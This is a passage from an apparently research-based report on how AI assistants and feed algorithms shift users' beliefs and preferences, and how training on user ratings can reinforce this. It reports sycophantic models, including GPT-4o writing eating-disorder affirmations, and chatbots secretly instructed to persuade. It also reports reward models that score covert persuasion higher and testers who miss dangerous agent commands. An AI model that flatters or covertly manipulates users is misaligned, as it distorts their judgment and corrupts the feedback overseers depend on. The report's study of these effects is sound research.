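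A separate group saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's and did not become more biased. Two other groups saw mislabeled answers. People who thought the classifier's answers came from a person reached 55.3% in the last block, and people who thought human answers came from an AI system reached 54.6%. So both the classifier's more biased answers and the belief that answers came from an AI system seem to have contributed to the increase in bias.

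An accurate system can improve people's judgment in the same way. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving right, and worked with each of three algorithms for 30 trials. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate one cut the average size of their errors from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were about equal relative to participants' starting performance.

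Glickman and Sharot also tested a widely used image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they prompted it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed White men. They then had 100 people repeatedly pick which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. Participants who saw the generated pictures chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing them and 38.2% afterward. Among those who saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

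All of these are changes in judgment. In the tasks with faces and dots, participants could earn a bonus for good performance, so it was reasonable to trust a system that they thought was better than themselves. Glickman and Sharot also did not continue the loop by training a second classifier on the more biased answers, or test whether the bias lasted beyond the experiment. They could measure bias only because half of the sets really were sadder, and there is no such correct answer for a preference like a taste for brisk emails.

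### Assistants that take the user's side

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then tested how such endorsement affects people in a dispute with someone.

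In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their past with one of two versions of the language model GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. In a simpler experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales with the agreeing assistant than with the disagreeing one.

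| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own dispute | Would a log of ratings and visits record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 | No |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 | No |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 | Yes |
| Stated likelihood of using the assistant again | +0.83 | +0.61 | Only if they did return |

People who got the agreeing assistant were less inclined to repair the relationship and rated the assistant more highly. A company would see their ratings but not what happened to the relationship. A reward model fitted to those ratings would score agreement more highly, so the next version of the assistant would agree more. Cheng and colleagues warn of this loop but did not train a model on their participants' ratings. The closest evidence for that step comes from the simulated users described earlier, where an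 assistant trained on the users' approval learned to encourage gambling.

In a third experiment, 801 people read replies that Cheng and colleagues attributed to either a person or an AI system. Participants trusted the supposed AI system less and rated its replies lower, but a reply's agreement with them affected their judgment about as much in both cases. People who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person in it. About 75% apologized or admitted fault after reading a reply that disagreed with them, compared with 50% after one that agreed.

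The main weakness is that the experiments compare an assistant that sides with the user to one that condemns them, so some of the difference may come from the condemnation. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral assistant because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. It is also unclear how many participants in the live experiment were misled. Users of an online forum had already judged the person in the imagined disputes to be in the wrong, but nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who came away feeling more justified may have been right.

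Willingness to make amends is closer to a want than anything the music or face experiments measured. But it may have fallen because people's beliefs changed. Someone who cares as much as ever about treating a friend fairly has less reason to apologize once an assistant has persuaded them that they did nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues also asked about intentions right after the conversation, and people may feel differently the next day.

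*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a longer study in which participants completed 12 sessions over three weeks. The finding in its title is closer to a preference shift because it concerns how much people enjoy something other than the assistant. If the change lasted, it could also lead people to use the assistant more often, and a company that counted visits would take this as a sign of a better product.

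### One open conversation

An assistant can also try to change someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that tested how well AI systems do this. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader, then rated their agreement again. The conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

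The toughest human opponents were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying and practicing against the AI system that had beaten them, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

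Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The groups of persuaders that made more factual claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

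Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the partner had made things up, and false claims were as closely associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. Their ratings would do little to help a company train an accurate assistant.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence. A donation is a choice, so it is stronger evidence than an opinion on a scale, but it does not show that donors came to care more about the charity in general. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither group showed a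 lasting effect, and the researchers detected no difference between people who had talked to the AI system and those who had talked to a fundraiser.

Opinions also mostly returned to where they had been. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 people from the first three experiments again after five to ten months. Among them, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A survey right after the conversation would have overstated the lasting effect of the AI systems almost sevenfold.

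### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of arguments hidden in ordinary chatbot use, whereas people who take part in a persuasion experiment have agreed to hear the argument. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the test began.

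For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of these people had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about an unrelated topic. The table compares the results with those of Hackenburg and colleagues.

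| | Hackenburg and colleagues: open | Velez and colleagues: open | Velez and colleagues: covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | One conversation | One conversation | Eight weeks of ordinary use |
| Comparison | Non-political chat | Ordinary chatbot, then unrelated chat | Ordinary chatbot |
| People compared | 2,782 who answered the follow-up | 1,406 | 2,566 |
| Change in opinion | 12.9 points out of 100 | 0.49 points on a five-point scale | 0.05 points on a five-point scale |
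| Change in the share taking the side argued | Not comparable | 21 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Months later | 1.9 points out of 100 | Not measured | Not measured |

The covert estimate of 1 percentage point has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true figure could be zero. On the finer scale, which combines three questions, the effect is 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), only just distinguishable from zero. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as large. Both results concern a stated policy preference, but people may have changed their answers because they learned new facts about basic income rather than because they wanted something different from government.

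The covert effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, yet after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. They then added an economics news story and suggested topics to the service, and the figure rose to 60%. They cite an analysis by Anthropic, Claude's developer, that found only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, although midterm elections were weeks away.

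The covert argument also had little effect on the people who received it. Velez and colleagues estimate that effect at 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The covert passages were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one, which fits the finding that AI systems persuade largely through volume.

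The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. If the open effect shrank to 14% of its original size, as it did in the British follow-up, it would be about 0.05 standard deviations, close to the covert effect.

That follow-up took place much later, though, and changes in opinion probably fade less in a few weeks. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue in favor of social media, and 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. Among participants who had an opening for the covert argument within a day of the final survey, the effect was about 0.10 standard deviations, still less than a third of the open conversation's. Timing seems to explain some of the gap but not most of it.

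### What this means for gradual manipulation

Velez and colleagues surveyed participants every week for seven weeks and found no detectable covert effect in any week and no clear sign that it was growing. Many people fear that an assistant could change its users' views slowly, in steps too small to notice. If the covert effect had continued to build at the same rate for a year, it would have reached about 0.22 standard deviations, more than half the effect of the open conversation. Still, the weekly results are good evidence that a hidden instruction to argue about one political topic is a weak way to change opinions, at least over two months.

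The effect could be smaller or larger in other settings. Velez and colleagues chose a topic on which few Americans have firm views, so a covert campaign on abortion or immigration would probably achieve less. But they also kept the instructions restrained, and participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which may have weakened the effect. A chatbot that a company trained specifically to persuade would probably be more effective.

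The experiment by Velez and colleagues is less informative about influence that develops because a system learns from its users. The covert chatbot argued with people, and some of them noticed. Compared with users of the ordinary chatbot, its users were 0.13 standard deviations more likely to think that it was trying to persuade them and 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages. Training on their ratings would tend to remove the behavior. The agreeable assistant in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also changed people's judgment, but people rated it higher for doing so, and training on those ratings would reinforce the behavior. A feedback loop is therefore more likely to produce an assistant that flatters people into a view than one that argues them out of it, and Velez and colleagues tested only the second kind of influence.

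Ratings may also favor persuasion that is harder to spot. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had received covertly persuasive replies and generated openly persuasive replies to the same messages. An existing reward model scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. A company that rewarded a chatbot both for persuading people and for pleasing them might end up with one that persuades more covertly.

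The covert chatbot also followed the same instructions throughout and did not learn from experience which arguments worked on which person. So far there is little evidence that tailoring arguments to each person makes them much more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) found that neither fitting a message to its reader nor having the reader interact with the AI system was much more persuasive than a single generic message. But fitting a message to someone's profile is different from learning what persuades them through months of trial and error.

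Findings about political opinions may also be a poor guide to how assistants affect tastes, habits and dependence. An assistant can argue about basic income only when the topic comes up, but every reply exposes the user to its style, and every task it completes is one the user did not practice. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a language model for advice every day for five days. Some used a model personalized with their earlier conversations or a survey they had filled in, and others used a model that was not personalized. The personalized models changed how people sought advice and shared information. Such changes directly affect preference learning because they alter what people ask an assistant and what it can learn about them. But five days is too short to show whether people had come to want the assistant's advice or had only got used to asking for it.

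## Records from deployed recommenders and assistants

Deployed services record the behavior of millions of people over months or years, which no laboratory experiment can match. But companies tend to release a new version to everyone within days, which leaves no comparison group, and they choose which results to publish. Independent experiments on social media feeds avoid both problems, though they depend on volunteers.

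### An update that trial users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. This is the best-documented case of a deployed assistant getting worse after a company gave users' approval more weight in training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts of its April update. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with fresher data and changes to the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting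 sycophancy.

A small change in the weight on user ratings can have a large effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on the ratings signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the total is the main score plus w times the ratings score, the frank reply has the higher total when w is below two-thirds. At w = 0.5, the frank reply totals 1.1 and the flattering reply 1.0. At w = 0.8, the totals are 1.16 and 1.24. If w rose from 0.5 to 0.8, a model trained to write the higher-scoring reply would switch from frankness to flattery, although users' tastes had not changed.

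Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions. The results looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, their choices between paired replies and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

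The trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because it relied heavily on the same kind of evidence. Training rewarded the model for earning approval, and the trial measured whether users approved.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating it, which ChatGPT wrote. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

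OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when users' ratings were good. It promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for expert testers' judgment, and in some cases an early trial with volunteers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Weighting long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that people tire of, but not with an assistant that changes people so that they remain satisfied, as in the example of Bob and his conspiracy theories.

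### What four days can show

The case is good evidence that approval from real users can help push an assistant towards flattery even when other reward signals oppose it. It is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and neither account compares versions with and without the new signal.

The two accounts also don't explain why trial users liked a model that drew so many complaints. People may have enjoyed the flattery at first and then tired of it. Or most people may have liked it throughout, while a minority disliked it strongly enough to complain. A company would need a longer trial to detect the first pattern, and would need to look beyond the average response to detect the second.

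The case provides no evidence that users changed in a lasting way. Most people had the update for only three or four days, and OpenAI reported no follow-up on what they believed or wanted afterward. The feedback loop completed only one round. A second round would have trained on ratings from people who had become used to flattery, and OpenAI probably prevented most of that by withdrawing the update.

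An earlier change in how people used ChatGPT did matter. OpenAI says people had begun asking it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before, and that the company had not made this use a primary focus. Its tests had not kept up with how people were using the product.

### Ranking posts by engagement or by stated preference

Social media companies have learned from users' behavior for longer than chatbot companies have. Their feeds mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, which includes clicks, likes, comments and viewing time. The main alternatives are to show posts chronologically or to rank them by what users say they want.

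Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared ranking Twitter (now X) posts by time, by engagement, and by users' stated preferences. Relative to the chronological feed, the engagement-based algorithm amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked. Ranking by stated preference reduced the anger and hostility in the feed, but may have increased the number of posts that agreed with what the user already thought.

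Asking people what they want therefore fixes one problem but may create another. The comparison also covers people's reactions to individual posts. To learn whether a feed changes people's attitudes, researchers have to assign feeds at random and measure attitudes after some time.

### Switching an algorithm on and off

A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. People used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. This could mean that feed algorithms don't affect attitudes, or that they do but switching them off doesn't undo the effect.

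Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest the chronological one. The table compares people who stayed on their usual feed with people who switched.

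| Outcome at the end | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Average share of priorities that Republicans favor | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
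| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on changed every outcome in the table, but switching it off had no detectable effect on any of them. When it was switched on, an index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.21. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change in either case.

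Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts users followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and some users began following conservative activists and kept following them after it was turned off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so these users continued to see the activists' posts.

This explanation is complicated by a difference between the two groups. Users who started on the chronological feed had moved away from the default, and they may be easier or harder to influence than other users. Sample size does not explain the difference in results, because the group that started on the algorithmic feed was three times as large, so a similar effect there should have been easier to detect.

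For preference learning, the accounts people follow matter as much as their opinions. Researchers sometimes propose a chronological feed as the baseline for how a person would have developed without an algorithm. If the algorithm has already influenced whom the person follows, the chronological feed still contains some of that influence. Such lasting influence also conflicts with the basic model of performative prediction, in which people have no memory of earlier versions of the algorithm.

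The change in policy priorities is the closest of these outcomes to a preference shift, but as in the basic-income experiment, it may reflect new beliefs instead of new wants.

### Six months with a different ranking

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested feeds designed to reduce hostility between political sides. They used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American presidential election. A control group kept each platform's usual ranking. The others got one of five alternatives, whose changes included moving up posts with compassionate or reasoned language, adding news from reliable sources, and replacing political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

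Together, the five alternative feeds reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has been growing by 0.6 points a year, so the feeds offset about two and a half years of growth, though the change in any one person's feelings was small. An earlier experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which reranked hostile political posts on X for ten days, changed the gap by 2.1 points.

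People shown the new rankings spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being, knowledge of the news and empathy for the other side did not detectably change. A company that judged the rankings by time spent would have reached opposite conclusions on X and Facebook. It would also have missed the change in hostility, which only a survey measured.

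The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their usual feeds on their phones. If the platforms themselves changed the ranking, the effect might be larger. It might also be different, because people who write posts would adapt to the new ranking too.

Both of these recent experiments changed attitudes slightly, and only on some measures. The experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on attitudes, but it removed an algorithm, whereas these two added or promoted content. Researchers who test a system only by removing it may therefore miss effects it has already had.

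### Conversations that could weaken users' judgment

Unlike a record of clicks, an assistant's log contains people's own words. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might leave someone less in charge of their own life by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their judgment of what is right or important, or leading them to act against their own values. For example, when someone asks whether their partner is manipulative, the assistant might confidently say yes, advise them to put self-protection first, and write a message for them to send.

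The researchers rated the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software.

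These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Moderate potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 245 conversations. If the classifier rated one in 20 of those a level too high, these errors would make up about a quarter of the conversations it rated severe.

Users mostly asked for what Claude gave them. They wanted to know whether they were in the wrong or what to write, and they usually accepted the answer with little resistance. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing with something they already suspected.

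Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. This fits the laboratory finding that people prefer an assistant that takes their side, but it is weaker evidence of cause. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. They may have given a thumbs-up only because they were grateful for help with a personal problem.

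Ratings were lower when the conversation contained signs that a person had acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that was not their own. Some users sent a message that Claude had written, then regretted it and said it did not sound like them. The method partly explains the low ratings, since the researchers counted expressions of regret among the signs. But the ratings suggest that a rating given before someone sends a message can differ from one given afterward.

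People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept giving high ratings, and most expressed no regret. A company that waited to see how its advice turned out would catch some of the bad messages but few of the false beliefs.

Preference shifts would be harder still to detect. In the main sample, the researchers found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgments. They could recognize a distorted value judgment only if the user said it was not really theirs, and someone whose values had changed completely would have no reason to say that. The method can therefore detect changes that people reject but not those they come to accept, and it can't distinguish welcome changes from harmful ones.

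### Ratings, reward models and a rising trend

High ratings for these conversations need not produce a worse assistant, because companies do not train on ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that gave Claude an opportunity to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The share of selected replies that took over the user's judgment changed little as the number of replies to select from grew, so the reward model did not amplify the problem, as raw ratings might have, but did not correct it either. Because the prompts were artificial, the test provides little evidence of how often this matters in ordinary use.

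Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before June, but the rise was spread over several months. Personal topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics doesn't fully explain the increase.

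The people giving ratings, or their reasons for rating, may have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 30 are worrying and 500 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model eliminates 400 of the complaints, the worrying share rises from 3% to 5% with no increase in worrying conversations. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. That would be a real change in behavior that the assistant helped to cause, but we cannot distinguish it from the other explanations using the ratings.

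### Experienced users check less and interrupt more

Coding agents offer a closer parallel to driver assistance, because the user supervises a system that does the work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands for the user. Until August 2026, it asked users by default to approve each action, though they could let it proceed without asking. An automated check then replaced these requests as the default on individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The usage records below predate that change.

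Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let an AI agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work it does after one instruction), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

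Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from inspecting each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but more interruptions do not necessarily mean closer attention. Users who have turned approval off have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action, which they could otherwise have refused to approve. Only about a third of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

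The comparison is also between different people. It covers users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that often may have delegated more from the start. Those who tried it, distrusted it and left are not among the experienced users.

In the month-long trials of partial automation, drivers also supervised the car less closely as they gained experience, and cameras recorded where they were looking. A log of approvals has no comparable record of the user's attention. Fewer checks can mean either complacency or justified trust, as the following invented example shows. An agent takes 100 actions in a user's first month and 100 in the sixth.

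| | Actions checked | Errors caught | Errors made | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 100 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Sixth month, justified trust | 50 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Sixth month, complacency | 50 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

An agent's log for the sixth month of use can look the same in two different situations. In one, the agent has improved and the user checks the actions most likely to go wrong. In the other, the agent is no better and the user has stopped reading carefully. To tell them apart, someone has to look for errors that the user missed.

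Some evidence suggests that users' trust in assistants is justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks from Anthropic staff doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that people who knew more about the task delegated more. A typical instruction from an expert led to 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions rated intermediate or higher ended in verified success 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novice sessions.

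But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was how well the user corrected Claude. Verified success required evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. Code with an error that nobody noticed could still pass the tests or get the user's confirmation, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code or threw it away.

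According to Anthropic's announcement of the automated check, researchers measured missed errors directly by replacing an approval request with a plainly dangerous command. Paid testers caught it only 13.6% of the time, and less often late in a session, which points towards complacency or fatigue. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users.

People may be right to trust an agent with routine work and still miss the rare action that matters. For a company that learns from its users, this affects the data as well as safety. An approval is evidence that the action was acceptable if the user read the request, but almost no evidence if they clicked by habit, and the log records both in the same way. If users check less as they gain experience, a growing share of approvals will be habitual.

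### Who leaves, who stays and what they would have wanted

In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for inclusion, and the researchers received 3,739 survey responses at the end. They found no sign that people dropped out at different rates under different rankings. This supports the comparison between groups, but it does not show how the rankings would have affected people who would never keep such an extension. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 22.7% of people told to switch feeds dropped out, against 20.9% of those told to stay. The researchers checked whether dropout could explain their results and concluded that it did not.

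Researchers can't do that kind of check with an ordinary log. Someone who follows an assistant's advice, regrets it and never returns leaves a conversation that looks successful, so the count of regrets in Claude's conversations is probably too low, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. They could not follow users from one conversation to the next. Someone who stays may do so because the assistant is useful, because it flatters them or because their work is stored there.

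Press reports and lawsuits describe some of the people whom logs miss. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy, for instance, was a response to a New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". Claims in lawsuits over chatbot harms are allegations until a court tests them. Even a proven case would establish what happened to one person, not how often it happens or whether a different assistant would have prevented it.

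Outsiders have limited ways to check any of this. Anthropic concedes that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the companies' own questions, and that public collections of conversations lean towards casual use. In spring 2026 it let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude's usage data. This widens the range of questions studied, but access to usage logs doesn't give researchers information that was never logged.

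The most important information missing from these records is what people would have wanted without the system. Random assignment lets researchers estimate this on average. For example, the views of people who stayed on X's chronological feed indicate roughly what those who switched would have thought about crime or Ukraine if they had stayed too. No such comparison exists for a person who has talked to an assistant every day for a year, and by then there may be few people left who have never used one.

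## Methods for learning preferences from users who respond

A company that wants to know how its assistant changes people has to start measuring before everyone has the assistant, because afterward there may be nobody left to compare users with, and it will be too late to ask users what they wanted beforehand. After these first measurements, the company can account for users' responses in training, weaken the assistant's incentive to change people, and keep measuring its effects after release.

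### Holding some users back

A holdout group consists of randomly chosen users who keep the old version while others get the new one. Because assignment is random, the two groups should start with similar tastes and tasks, and outside events should affect both alike.

In the earlier writing-assistant example, approval of reports rose from 40% in January to 60% in June. If a holdout group still using January's assistant had also reached 60%, the new version could not explain the rise. If the holdout group had stayed at 40%, the new version would be the cause, but the company still wouldn't know whether that version wrote better reports, changed people's tastes or drove away users who disliked its reports.

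Varying the exposure gives more information. The company could randomly give people the new style in none, a quarter, half or all of their replies, and see whether the response grows steadily or jumps at some point. It could also randomize the date on which people get the update. On any given day, some users would have had it for three months and others for one, so the company could separate the effect of getting used to the assistant from the effect of the season. Comparisons of American seat-belt laws relied on a similar spread of dates, though legislators chose those dates, so they were not random.

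Holdout groups become less useful the longer they run. If an update is good, people without it have a reason to leave, and the group that remains becomes less like the users it is supposed to represent.

### When the update reaches the holdout group anyway

A holdout comparison assumes that one person's version of the assistant does not affect anyone else. But people with the update send brisk emails to colleagues in the holdout group, who may come to see brisk emails as normal. The gap between the groups then shrinks even though the update has changed everyone.

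Shared training data can have the same effect without any contact between users. If the company retrains both versions on everyone's ratings, the old version learns from people who are using the new one. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). They think a test should include the loop between an algorithm and its own users, which will still exist after release, but not the loop between the two algorithms, which exists only because of the test.

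Invented numbers can illustrate the model. Suppose an update by itself adds 5 points to approval, and training on other people's data adds more, in proportion to how many people supply the data. For someone with the update, data from others who have it add at most 4 points, and data from users of the old version add at most 2. For someone in the holdout group, data from people with the update add at most 3 points. Half of the users get the update.

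| Design | Rise with the update | Rise in the holdout group | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the update, compared with nobody | 9 | 0 | 9 (the true effect) |
| Both versions train on all the data | 8 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Each version trains on its own users' data | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| The groups consist of users whose data do not affect each other | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Separating the data stops the holdout group from benefiting from the other group's data, but with an even split, each version then learns from only half as many people. One version can lose more data than the other, especially if the groups differ in size. If only 5% of users get the update, the company could train the comparison version on an equally small group and leave everyone else out of the analysis. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that completely separating the data is often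 infeasible.

The last design in the table randomizes clusters of similar users instead of individuals. For a writing assistant, the clusters could be whole companies, which would also put colleagues who read each other's emails in the same test group. But a test with 40 companies gives much less precise results than one that assigns their 40,000 employees individually, and clusters are never completely separate.

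Brennan and colleagues found signs of the problem in a live test that showed people in some countries more recently published content. In the other countries, people engaged more with recent content when their tastes overlapped more with those of people in the treated countries. This is consistent with data from the treated countries changing what everyone else saw, but Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison is not rigorous evidence of cause.

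Nian Si's *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the pooled data but weighting each record by how likely it was to come from each group. An algorithm then learns little from records that its own users would rarely have produced. Brennan and colleagues object that these probabilities may be hard to estimate. None of these adjustments to the training data would correct for people influencing each other directly.

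### Asking people before and after

The company can record what people want before they get an update and compare it with what they want afterward. For example, it can ask them to rank several styles of email and say how much they would like to rely on the assistant.

People's answers also change for no clear reason, as the repeated questions about kidney patients showed. The company should ask both groups twice. If 12% of the holdout group and 15% of the people with the update change their favorite style, the update accounts for about 3 of the 15 percentage points.

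Asking the question can also affect people. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people formed preferences as they answered, and gave different answers depending on whether they chose between options, rated them or priced them. Someone who has just ranked five styles of email may notice style for the first time. The company can check for this by asking only a random half of each group beforehand and comparing the two halves later.

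Users' later judgments can reflect consequences they didn't know about when they gave a thumbs-up. A month after someone sends an email, the company could show it to them again and ask whether they still approve, since by then they may know that it offended a client.

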